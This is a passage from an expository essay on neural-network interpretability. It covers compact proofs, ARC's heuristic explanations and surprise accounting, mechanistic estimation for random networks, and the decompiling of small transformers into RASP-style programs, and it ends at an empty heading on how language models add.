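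This account allows a much shorter proof. Because the head averages, a mixture of smaller numbers can, roughly speaking, do no more harm than the worst of them alone. The computer therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. For the sequence (12, 57, 30, 20), it keeps the largest number, 57, and the last one, 20, which has a special role, and fills the other two places with the same value, either 12 or 30.

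An even shorter proof avoids considering combinations of three numbers, but it has to find the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts it, where y is 0 or 10. Together they always contribute 0, but their separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so the proof has to allow for a total of −10, which never occurs. The team reduced this gap by moving the predictable share of one part into the other before looking for worst cases.

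| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Parts taken separately, with the correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Parts taken separately, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| No calculation | 0 | 0% |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding, which the team measured by how few quantities a proof leaves for the computer to fill in. Where the team lacked understanding, it could not shorten the proof. For example, it never found a way to verify the copying step with little computation, and had to multiply out that step's matrices in full. The accuracy of the understanding mattered too, since proofs that assume attention depends only on the size of a number gave better guarantees for networks in which this was closer to the truth. The relationship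 was loose and explained 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

*Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation, however it was found. A wrong explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, not a false one, because a separate argument establishes that the computed figure never exceeds the true accuracy. The later proofs about networks that combine permutations used the test in this way.

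### From worst cases to best guesses

Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle that more effort may not remove. The attention weights in their networks come from several matrices multiplied together. Replacing the product with a simple approximation leaves a small error. But if we approximate each matrix first and assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude too large for the guarantee to be useful. The errors do not build up like this in the actual network, and there may be no short explanation of why.

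The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group that funded the project, concluded that proofs are the wrong long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must cover every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour being explained. Proving that something has no pattern is also hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians generally expect it.

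ARC proposes assuming that there is no pattern until someone points one out. The best guess for the share of zeros among the digits of π is then 1/10, which anyone who discovered a pattern in the digits would revise. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that an early curve detector excites a later one, they assume that no other unit cancels the effect unless they come across one.

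For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC followed the reasoning of the 95.3% proof but estimated the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds had been. But a heuristic explanation can be badly wrong if it misses a pattern, whereas a proof that misses the same pattern only gives a weaker guarantee.

### Counting surprise

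ARC needed another way to tell good heuristic explanations from bad ones, and proposed to add up two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. Their sum closely resembles the two-part code for description length.

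ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves that receive the same inputs and feed into a final gate. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

We might first notice that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is true three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits of surprise. Next, we notice that the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern across 15 pairs of positions, which takes 15 bits to specify. The pattern makes the halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.1%. Finally, we notice that the bottom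 half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and an AND wherever the top half has an OR. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each of seven pairs. The bottom half is now the exact negation of the top, just as "not a or not b" is the negation of "a and b". A statement or its negation is always true, so the output is always TRUE and carries no surprise.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
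|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation depends on the pattern of NOT gates, but that pattern saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself. This raises a concern about ARC's plan to search for explanations by gradient descent, because a search that keeps only what helps immediately could easily discard such a piece.

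To decide when to stop looking, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, which for a trained network cannot exceed the number of bits in its weights. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Under the same rule, if a network has memorised random labels, ARC accepts the list of memorised answers as the explanation unless another has a lower total surprise.

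### Competing with sampling

Surprise is hard to count for a large network, and ARC has since worked mostly with a different standard. Under this standard, set out in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation should allow an estimate of the network's average output that is at least as accurate as one from sampling, for the same amount of computation. Sampling is the ordinary method, which runs the network on N random inputs and takes the mean. Its expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N.

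Suppose a network gives a certain output only when three conditions hold, each true for one input in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the output has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the output itself would take around 10¹⁸ runs.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator match the accuracy of sampling and is no longer than the network's own weights, up to a constant factor. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network with 20-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate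 the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing yet connects the tested inputs with the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs to be given that explanation before it can answer 1.

The approach depends on ARC's assumption that behaviour too unlikely to be a coincidence always has a structural reason. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Perhaps several gates share inputs, which an explanation could point out. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and their 1,024 combinations happen to split unevenly. The explanation would then name the ten bits, and the computer would check the combinations. Mathematicians often reason from similar assumptions, but nobody has proved the general claim.

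Someone could cheat by writing the right answer into the explanation, so ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. ARC does not require the estimator to verify that the explanation is true, so anyone relying on the estimate has to trust the process that produced the explanation, which they would not have to do with a compact proof.

Finding the explanation is a further problem. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights might in principle be just as unreadable. ARC hopes to avoid this by building the explanation during training, as each piece of structure appears, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer acknowledges that this is far off.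 He says that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, and that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into better estimates.

### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC has met its standard for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a plain kind of layered network, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network.

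If the input to a single ReLU unit follows a standard bell curve, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. In a deep network, values no longer follow a bell curve once they have passed through a ReLU, so the algorithm carries summary numbers called cumulants from each layer to the next. First cumulants are averages, second cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher ones describe departures from the bell curve. Tracking more of them takes more computation and usually gives a better estimate.

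Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers with n units each, the best version of their method needs about n times less computation than sampling if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer and the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare outputs. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that sampling often still does better when the methods are compared by running time, because nobody has seriously optimised the new code.

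This is a success for the standard, but a random network has learned nothing, and the algorithm used no explanation beyond the weights. ARC calls the result part of the "base case" of an induction. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the algorithm would need an explanation to identify which ones to track. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve on these estimators, describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

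Plain sampling is also a fairly weak baseline. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes earlier experiments on small trained transformers. Methods that used the networks' internals estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but worse than the best methods that only ran the network on cleverly chosen inputs. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given a record of how the network was trained. If so, mechanistic methods should be compared with the best available testing methods.

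### Ten, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. It shows how far researchers have got in fully explaining trained networks. The models ARC has studied most take in a sequence of numbers one at a time, then output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so its task is just to find the smaller one. It fails on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC divided the inputs into six regions where the output is a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions, the weights favour the right answer. In the other two, the model is right because the weights are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, and the remaining mismatch accounts for the errors. The surprise totals 40 bits, of which 14 come from the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 from the first four regions and 22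 from the two near-equalities. Training plausibly required about 40 bits of selection to produce the model, so ARC counts it as fully understood.

The next model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through its regions one by one already took too much computation, but ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and thinks it more or less understands the model.

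ARC got stuck trying to explain a network with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. It could make sense of five of the 16 hidden units. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest with one position left out. For the sequence (3, 9, 5), leaving out each position in turn gives maxima of 9, 5 and 9. The maximum drops to 5 when the 9 is left out, which gives the position of the largest number and the value of the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's other units have denser connections and do not correspond to units in the handmade one, and the approximations get worse as the units get more complicated. ARC would regard an estimate that merely matched sampling on this model as a major breakthrough.

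ARC passed a small version of Lillicrap and Kording's test by writing a capable network without training it. The handmade network was more accurate than the trained one. ARC still could not explain the trained network, so it is evidently possible to know a good way to do a task without knowing how a particular network does it.

### Explanation or certificate

ARC does not expect that people can read the explanations it is looking for. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and *AlgZoo* concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for the project. One might reasonably call such an explanation a certificate, because it justifies believing a claim about a network without telling us why the claim is true.

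Running a network on every input perfectly certifies a claim about its behaviour but explains nothing, so certifying a claim cannot be enough. ARC's standard also requires an explanation to contain regularities that save work on many questions. This requirement also fixes a weakness in Woodward's account, which gave no reason to prefer any explanation to the weights. Using the weights to answer a question about one input takes little computation, but using them to answer a question about an average over billions of inputs takes a great deal. An object that lets us answer the second kind of question with less computation has captured something about the network that is hard to get from the weights.

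An explanation that an algorithm can use may still not help anyone understand the network. Potochnik holds that an explanation must be able to create human understanding, so a file as opaque as the network would fail however well an algorithm used it. This requirement matters in practice because an estimator is used to answer precisely stated questions about specified inputs, while people also read explanations to find out what they should have asked. Aytekin looked at five leaves of a tree and discovered that his network had not learned the symmetry of x², which a guaranteed accuracy figure would not have shown him.

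However, human-readable explanations have often been unreliable. Two incompatible formulas passed the same test on the XOR network, and a carry variable that Llama probably does not use passed tests that many researchers would have accepted. In both cases a reader could have felt that she understood the network. An estimate of accuracy can at least be compared with the true value. For a precise, high-stakes question, such as how often a controller exceeds a limit, a reliable figure from an unreadable explanation is more useful than a readable explanation that may be false.

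For small networks, understanding the mechanism and being able to prove or predict behaviour have mostly gone together, since Gross and colleagues could shorten their proofs only where they understood the mechanism. But either is possible without the other. The researchers at ARC can describe five units of the 432-parameter model in plain words and still cannot predict the model's accuracy from its structure. Their algorithm, however, predicts the average output of a random network, even though there is little to understand about such a network.

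## Extracting programs from trained networks

ARC does not need its explanations to be readable, but other researchers want code that a person can follow. Several groups have written software that produces such code from a trained network. They usually begin by choosing a programming language or type of formula that resembles the network's operations.

### A language for transformers

A transformer works on all the tokens of a text at once. Its attention heads move information between positions, and its MLP layers process each position separately. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language based on these two kinds of step.

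A RASP program handles lists with one entry per token. Arithmetic and comparisons apply to each entry separately, as an MLP layer does. To move information, a program uses `select`, which determines which positions each position looks at, and `aggregate`, which averages the values found there. Together they do the work of an attention head. This program reverses a string:

```
opposite = select(indices, length - 1 - indices, ==)
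output = aggregate(opposite, tokens)
```

The letters of "hey" have the indices 0, 1 and 2, so `length - 1 - indices` is 2, 1 and 0. Position 0 therefore attends to position 2, position 1 to itself, and position 2 to position 0. Each position attends to only one letter, so averaging leaves that letter unchanged and the output is "yeh". The same two lines reverse a string of any length.

RASP leaves out operations that transformers lack, such as a loop that repeats as often as the input requires. If a task has a RASP program, some transformer can do the task that way, but a trained transformer may do it differently. Weiss and colleagues compared their programs with transformers trained on the same tasks. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that the attention patterns agreed to varying degrees, and only partly for reversing a string.

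### Earlier work on networks and programs

Researchers were extracting programs from networks long before transformers existed. Weiss and colleagues cite methods going back to 1996 for extracting finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that may change state with each symbol it reads. For example, an automaton with two states can track whether it has seen an even or odd number of 1s. A recurrent network resembles a finite automaton because it reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size.

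In 2024, Michaud and colleagues built a more recent system of this kind, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis). It converts a recurrent network's memory into whole numbers, then uses symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs, to produce a Python program. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) report in *Weights to Code* that MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 21 of 24 whole-number tasks, most of them from MIPS's own benchmark. They left out tasks whose rules don't fit a simple formula, such as recognising palindromes, so this is not MIPS's score on the full benchmark.

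*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) works in the opposite direction, compiling a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction. Because researchers know which program such a network runs, they can use it to test whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. But Tracr reserves separate directions for every variable, which training rarely does, so a method that passes this test could still fail on an ordinary network.

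Friedman and colleagues took another approach in 2023 with Transformer Programs, training modified transformers with discrete variables and discrete attention so that a fixed procedure could convert the finished network into code. Their work did not address how to get a short program from a transformer that was not designed for such conversion.

### An exact translation with 16 million lines

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) present a method for extracting programs from ordinary transformers. They trained small GPT-2-style networks, each on a single task such as sorting numbers or copying a string. Their software translates a network exactly into a program and then simplifies the program.

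The programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect of RASP. In D-RASP, `select` gives each position a score rather than a yes or no, and `aggregate` takes an average weighted by those scores, as real attention does. A program can also contain any table of numbers or any function copied from the network.

The translation starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. The network adds their representations, and an attention head computes its scores by multiplying the sum at one position by the sum at another. Just as (a + b)(c + d) has four terms, each score has four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part becomes a `select` line. The head then averages the tokens and positions it attends to, which creates two new variables for later layers.

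Layer normalisation gets in the way of this. Before most steps, a transformer rescales the activations at each position by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. The spread depends on all the variables at once, so the parts no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

(x − mean) / spread · γ + β  →  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

Here γ and β are learned numbers, and γ′ is the replacement. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program produces exactly the same outputs as the network. They also prove that weighted sums of the program's variables reproduce the network's internal state at every layer, so the program has both behavioural and explanatory faithfulness.

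The program is also enormous. In a network with four heads per layer, each head makes an averaged copy of every existing variable, so two variables become ten. Huang and colleagues also split each MLP layer into separate functions, one per variable, which doubles the number to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, giving 20,000 after four layers. Each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, so the number of lines grows even faster, from 56 for a one-layer network to 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

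These totals depend only on the numbers of layers and heads. A program translated from an untrained network of the same shape would have just as many lines, so the translation is a trivial description, like the tables and trees discussed earlier.

### Simplifying the program

The second stage removes whatever the network does not need for its task. The software replaces one variable's contribution to a later step with a constant and checks whether the outputs change. It does this for many contributions at once by giving each an adjustable gate, then training the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the network's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, it prunes whole connections between components before individual lines.

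The software then tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with named library operations called primitives, such as "look at the same token", "look at the previous position" and "keep only the largest entry". A program's match accuracy is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network at every position where the network has to answer. Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if some program reaches 90% match accuracy, a threshold they chose by common sense. They keep the shortest program that reaches it.

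For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs both simplified to the same three lines. The simplified program computes each letter's share of the string, uses the shares as scores and picks the letter with the highest score. It is informative because its length and content depend on what training produced.

Simplification can also show that different networks work the same way. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on this task from different random starting points, pruning left seven different circuits, but all ten networks gave the same program. The program doesn't specify which head does the averaging, so it describes all ten.

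A program for nested brackets shows how much an extracted program explains. The network reads strings in which "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and at most four brackets may be open at once. At each step it has to name every symbol that could come next, including an end marker. This is the extracted program, with its variables renamed:

```
shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = element_wise_op(shares)
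logits = project(inp=scores, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line computes the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker among the symbols so far. The second line turns these shares into scores, and the last two lines allow every symbol with a positive score. According to Huang and colleagues, the second line allows "a" if the number of a's minus the number of b's is less than four, "b" if there are more a's than b's, and the end marker if the two numbers are equal.

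The program has to recover these numbers from shares, and it can do so because every string has exactly one start marker. After "aaaa", the start marker's share is 1/5 and the share of "a" is 4/5. The difference between the shares of "a" and "b" is four times the start marker's share, so four brackets are open and only "b" is allowed.

The four lines do not contain this rule. The second line applies a function that no primitive could replace, and Huang and colleagues worked out the rule by examining the function's outputs for sample inputs. Most operations of each type in their programs also had no primitive replacement. Primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the functions taken from MLP layers. The number of lines can therefore be a poor guide to description length. The program for sorting has five lines, but one of them uses a table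 with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers, which gives it more than 22,000 entries. People can summarise the table in a sentence (each number is matched with the next larger one), but they have to work out that summary themselves.

The programs are also approximate, with an average match accuracy of 95%. Replacing parts with primitives lowered the accuracy from 92% to 80% for a program that solves three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts. Both then fell below the threshold they had met to count as successes.

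Extracted programs can also reveal changes in a network's method that are not apparent from its outputs. One network learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. Early in training, it matched the current symbol and the one before it separately and added the results. Later, it combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable and matched that instead. It did the task almost perfectly at both stages.

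### What a failed decompilation shows

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For the best network on each task, decompilation succeeded as follows:

| Type of task | Networks that handle longer inputs | Networks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

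This agrees with a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues conclude that networks that generalise often contain such programs, and that the others probably don't. They regard the failures as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method.

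The successes are good evidence for the first half of this conclusion, but the failures are weaker evidence for the second. Decompilation failed on five formal languages even though their networks generalised, with perfect scores at every length. It failed because those networks needed real layer normalisation. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not up to 3 deep. It would be odd if only the depth-3 network had no short program. More likely, its program includes the division that D-RASP leaves out. Such cases make up five of the 22 tasks with networks that generalise, though Huang and colleagues say they seem uncommon.

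Another of the five languages contains the strings of 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. An automaton with two states can recognise it by switching to "yes" after a 0, switching to "no" after a 1, and keeping its current state after a 2. But theory predicts that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express this language. We don't know whether the network works like the automaton, and searching only for D-RASP programs is a poor way to determine this.

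The networks that did not generalise also faced a harder test, because the program had to match them on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including the long ones they mostly got wrong. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs, requiring a match only up to 50 tokens, and could decompile three of them. Those three had a simple program for the inputs they had learned to handle. Some other failures are little evidence about whether programs can describe networks. The network trained on binary addition, for example, was right only half the time even on short inputs, so it had not learned an addition algorithm to extract.

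Some evidence also supports Huang and colleagues' interpretation. When they kept the original layer normalisation, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. For the other three of the six networks, restricting the test to short inputs made no difference. These networks may lack a short program, at least one built from heads, MLP layers and the paths between them. However, the link with generalisation is not strict, since two of ten networks on the interleaved majority task could be decompiled although none generalised. A failed decompilation therefore shows that this search found no short program in this language, and we need further evidence to conclude that the network has none.

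### Training a network to be readable

Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this uncertainty by changing the network before training. In their Discrete Transformer, each layer adds its results to a list of separate numbers instead of mixing them with earlier results. An attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP normally reads just two numbers. Early in training, each input to a component can be a blend of several numbers, but the training procedure gradually narrows it to one.

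The software can then analyse each component separately. For an attention head, it tests whether the head always copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For a small MLP, it uses symbolic regression, which repeatedly modifies candidate formulas and keeps those that fit best. The software then works backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula.

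In one task, the network has to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Writing p for the previous bit and c for the current one, and combining two copies of p, the extracted program is

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(c − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17c + 0.17p

This expression is short and symbolic but hard to understand. Apart from rounding, it multiplies out to p + c − 2pc, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. The simplified formula is easier to read but less faithful to the network, which does not compute the product pc as a separate step.

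MIPS solved 21 of 24 tasks, and the Discrete Transformer produced perfectly accurate programs for 20 of the same 24. Its worst failures were a physics task about magnetism, at 2% accuracy, and division by three, at 67%. MIPS cannot represent continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, but the Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks that involve them. All of these tasks were small, and the sequences usually had ten elements.

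The restrictions that make the network readable also limit what it can compute. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues found averages over every earlier symbol in one step. A head that copies from one position cannot do this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such computations may therefore need more layers as the input gets longer. However, they extended the method to one averaging task by allowing ordinary attention.

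The restrictions also influence which program the network learns. A network trained to find the larger of two numbers normally uses its MLPs, but without them it learned to pick the larger number by attention. In a task about a spring, the usual program was

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two values of y, the network learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. The two formulas are equivalent, since using the first formula to replace its own yₜ₋₁ term gives the second. Zhang and colleagues present this control over the formula's form as an advantage, and it is one for a scientist who wants a particular form. But it also means we cannot learn from the extracted program how an ordinary transformer would do the same task.

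The better approach therefore depends on whether the network already exists. A readable replacement reveals little about a network already in use, just as ARC's handmade network did not explain the trained one. But someone who can still choose which network to use may prefer the replacement if it does the task well enough. An intermediate option is to retrain the existing network so that it is easier to decompile. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that developers can retrain language models to work without real layer normalisation and lose little performance. This removes one obstacle to decompilation, but the resulting explanation applies to the retrained model.

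### Programs for attention heads in language models

Huang and colleagues do not apply their method to language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) attempt the more limited task of finding programs that predict where each attention head attends, and leave the rest of the model as it is.

Hayes and colleagues showed a language model examples of one head's attention and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text. They allowed one round of corrections to the function. To score it, they added up the smaller of the real and predicted weights for every pair of tokens and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and the previous token 0.2, a program that gives the first token all the weight scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. They produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four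 models, for about $150.

With the best available program for each head, the average score was 79% for Llama-3B. For GPT-2, it was 69% according to the main text and 61% according to the appendix. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, a program written for another head scored higher than the one written for that head. This may be because many heads do similar things, but a large library of programs also makes it easier to find one that fits by chance.

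Hayes and colleagues therefore also replaced heads in the models with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16% on average. The models also did about as well as before on question-answering tests with up to 30–40% of their heads replaced. With programs of the wrong type, replacing only 5–10% of the heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

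But the tests do not always show that the programs capture what the heads do. In GPT-2, replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same question-answering results as deleting them, until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted. In TinyLlama, the same was true for about the first third. Many of the best-matched heads mostly attend to the first token, and removing them has little effect on the model. The comparison is informative only once it includes heads whose removal does affect the results, and at that point programs did better than deletion.

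Even an accurate program of this kind explains only part of a head. It predicts which tokens the head attends to, but not what information the head copies from them. It also takes the original text as input, whereas a head in a late layer takes activations computed by earlier layers. Some programs use an existing parser to analyse a sentence's grammar. Such a program can show that a head follows grammatical structure, but not how the model computed that structure, and its few lines depend on the parser's much longer code.

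## Whether large networks contain a simple program to find

Researchers have decompiled small transformers trained for one task, but in language models they have found programs only for single attention heads. Better tools might find programs for whole language models. But large networks may contain no short program, in which case better tools would not help.

### Training as a search for programs

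Furman makes the hopeful case in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, where he proposes that deep learning succeeds because training in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data, built from small, reusable parts. He compares training to an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can do this exactly, and even approximate versions take exponentially long. Furman suggests that training reaches similar results by a completely different method.

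His most direct evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have studied. Besides the small transformers that use trigonometry to add, he cites InceptionV1, the image network with the curve detectors. Its dog-head unit draws on units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the network uses the same edge detectors to recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

The rest of his evidence is indirect. Approximating an arbitrary smooth function takes a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so networks of practical size could not classify photographs unless the task had some special structure. Furman thinks the task has this structure because it can be done in steps. He also cites a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained the same image network twice, once with correct labels and once with random ones. The network fitted both sets almost perfectly,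 but it did well on new images only after training on the correct ones. It could have memorised either set, so something about training seems to favour general rules when the data contain them.

This evidence is also consistent with the network containing no simple program. For example, a network with ten thousand partial rules, each right about some photographs, would also do well on new photographs and need far fewer parameters than an arbitrary function.

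Furman describes his idea as far from finished. He has no definition of a program in terms of continuous weights, and he cannot yet explain how training, which only makes small local changes, would find short programs efficiently. Training sometimes fails to find them. A commenter on his post recalls an experiment in which a network had to answer a yes-or-no question about each of several simple images, then report whether the number of yeses was odd. The program for this is short, but training stopped working at around four images. When the network was also trained on the correct answer for each image, training worked for up to 20. A short program for a task may therefore exist even if no trained network contains it.

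### Looking for a program in a microprocessor

An obvious objection to Furman is that most networks look nothing like programs inside. He concedes that clean and complete results are very rare. His reply relies on a study of a system that certainly does run programs, by Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip as it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

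They began by removing transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred affected only some of the games. These transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add binary digits, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them was a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Other transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they were not directly involved in producing it.

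Some findings were partly right. A method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another correctly showed that the chip's registers influence its accumulator (both store numbers that the chip is working on), but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But none of these findings showed that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what engineering students learn about it.

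Furman argues that neural networks may also look messy because researchers are examining them at the wrong level. Researchers did make this mistake with the network that multiplies modulo 113. But Jonas and Kording knew in advance that their chip ran programs, and we don't know this about a language model. The comparison weakens an objection to Furman's hypothesis but gives the hypothesis little support. If any amount of mess is compatible with a hidden program, the only convincing evidence for one would be a shorter description at another level.

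The chip also suggests that finding the program might explain less than one would hope. The chip runs the same fetch-and-decode cycle for all three games. Someone who understood this cycle perfectly would still need the code of *Donkey Kong*, which is stored outside the processor, to explain what happens on the screen. In a neural network, any general procedure and any stored material are mixed in the same weights.

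### Stored knowledge and hard circuits

The opposing view is that most of a large network is stored material. Lillicrap and Kording argued for this on the grounds that many facts about the world don't follow from any principle. Another version places more emphasis on partial rules. In this version, training produces a huge number of small procedures, each useful for some inputs, and the network adds up their contributions. In either case, a network could work in a perfectly regular way and still have no short description.

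A more technical objection comes from circuit complexity, the study of what small Boolean circuits can and cannot compute. Any network running on a computer amounts to a Boolean circuit, and circuits have proved very hard to reason about. For decades, mathematicians could not show that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs circuits whose size grows faster than in proportion to the size of the input, although most believed that many do. The objection is that if experts know so little about circuits in general, nobody should expect a general method for understanding the circuits that training produces.

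This is a good argument about arbitrary circuits, but training doesn't produce arbitrary circuits. Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key. Someone could write such a function into a network's weights by hand. But if training could learn one from examples in a reasonable time, it could also break modern cryptography. So training probably can't produce some of the least readable circuits.

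Training can still produce many unreadable circuits, such as those of networks that have memorised random labels. The worst case shows that no method can work for every circuit, but it is little evidence of how readable trained networks usually are.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic for a different reason. They think the obstacle to understanding deep learning is its complexity rather than a lack of access, and that a theory is emerging which accurately predicts average behaviour instead of proving what happens in the worst case. They compare this theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Their examples include scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to quantities such as its size. These simple laws describe networks in bulk, as the gas laws describe a gas without following any molecule,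 so they could all be true even if no individual language model contained a short program.

### How language models add

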